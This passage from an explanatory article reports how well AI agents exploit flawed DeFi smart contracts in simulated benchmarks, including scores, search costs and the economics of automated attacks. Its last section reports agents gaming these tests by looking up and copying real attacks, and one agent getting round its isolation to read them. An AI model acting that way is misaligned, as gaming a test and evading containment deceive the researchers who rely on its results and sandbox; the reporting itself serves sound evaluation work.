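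The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 43.7 per cent on exploits of all types, measured by how much of the real attacker's profit it obtained. The agents were told the type of flaw and the function that contained it. When they had to find the flaw themselves, the best score was 37.5 per cent, and their most common mistake was to label an accounting error as price manipulation. Scores for finding flaws fell by 12 to 16 points on attacks from 2025 onwards, which were less likely to be in the models' training data.

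In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason of the investment firm a16z tested only price manipulation. They gave 20 past Ethereum cases to an agent based on GPT-5.4. It exploited 2 without help and 14 with guidance that the researchers had drawn from the same cases. In every case it failed to exploit, it still identified the flaw.

Some of the failures were errors in estimating G. One protocol cancelled any transaction that put its pool more than about 2 per cent out of balance. The real attacker had made a profit within that limit, as the Harvest attacker did under a 3 per cent check. The agent found the limit, calculated that the profit possible within it was too small, and gave up. Park and Gleason first counted only profits above $10,000 as a success. When they lowered the threshold to $100, the agent persisted longer and succeeded more often.

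Newer models have probably closed some of this gap. One of the 12 contracts in the updated SCONE-bench was Makina's, whose share price depended on readings from Curve pools. According to Cheng and colleagues, only Mythos Preview exploited it within eight tries. That is one case, but the exploit required the kind of multi-step price attack that GPT-5.4 had failed to carry out. Models released since these tests are likely to do better.

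#### The cost of searching

These tests start with contracts already known to be flawed or to have been attacked. A real attacker also has to pay to search contracts that have no flaw, which adds to C. Xiao and colleagues measured this cost by running GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. The search cost $3,476 and produced two working exploits worth $3,694, an average profit of $109 each. Neither exploit involved a price. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

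A profit that small would hardly tempt anyone, but it would grow if computing became cheaper. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process to produce a successful exploit fell by 70 per cent. If the cost of the whole search fell by as much, the profit would rise to about $1,300 per exploit. Defenders can run the same search before they deploy a contract, but they then have to repair the flaws they find, and in *CyberChainBench* the agents were worse at repairs than at attacks.

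#### Agents that cheated on these tests

The public record that makes these tests possible also contains the real attacks, which an agent can copy. In Park and Gleason's first trial, the agent had access to a website that lists blockchain transactions, and it exploited 10 of the 20 contracts. They then found that it had looked up the real attacks and copied them. When they cut off this access, the success rate fell to 2 in 20. The grader's input was accurate, as with other agents that retrieved a known solution, because the copied attacks did make a profit in the simulator. In a later run, an agent got round the isolation and again read the real attack, so the researchers restricted the commands it could send to the simulated blockchain.
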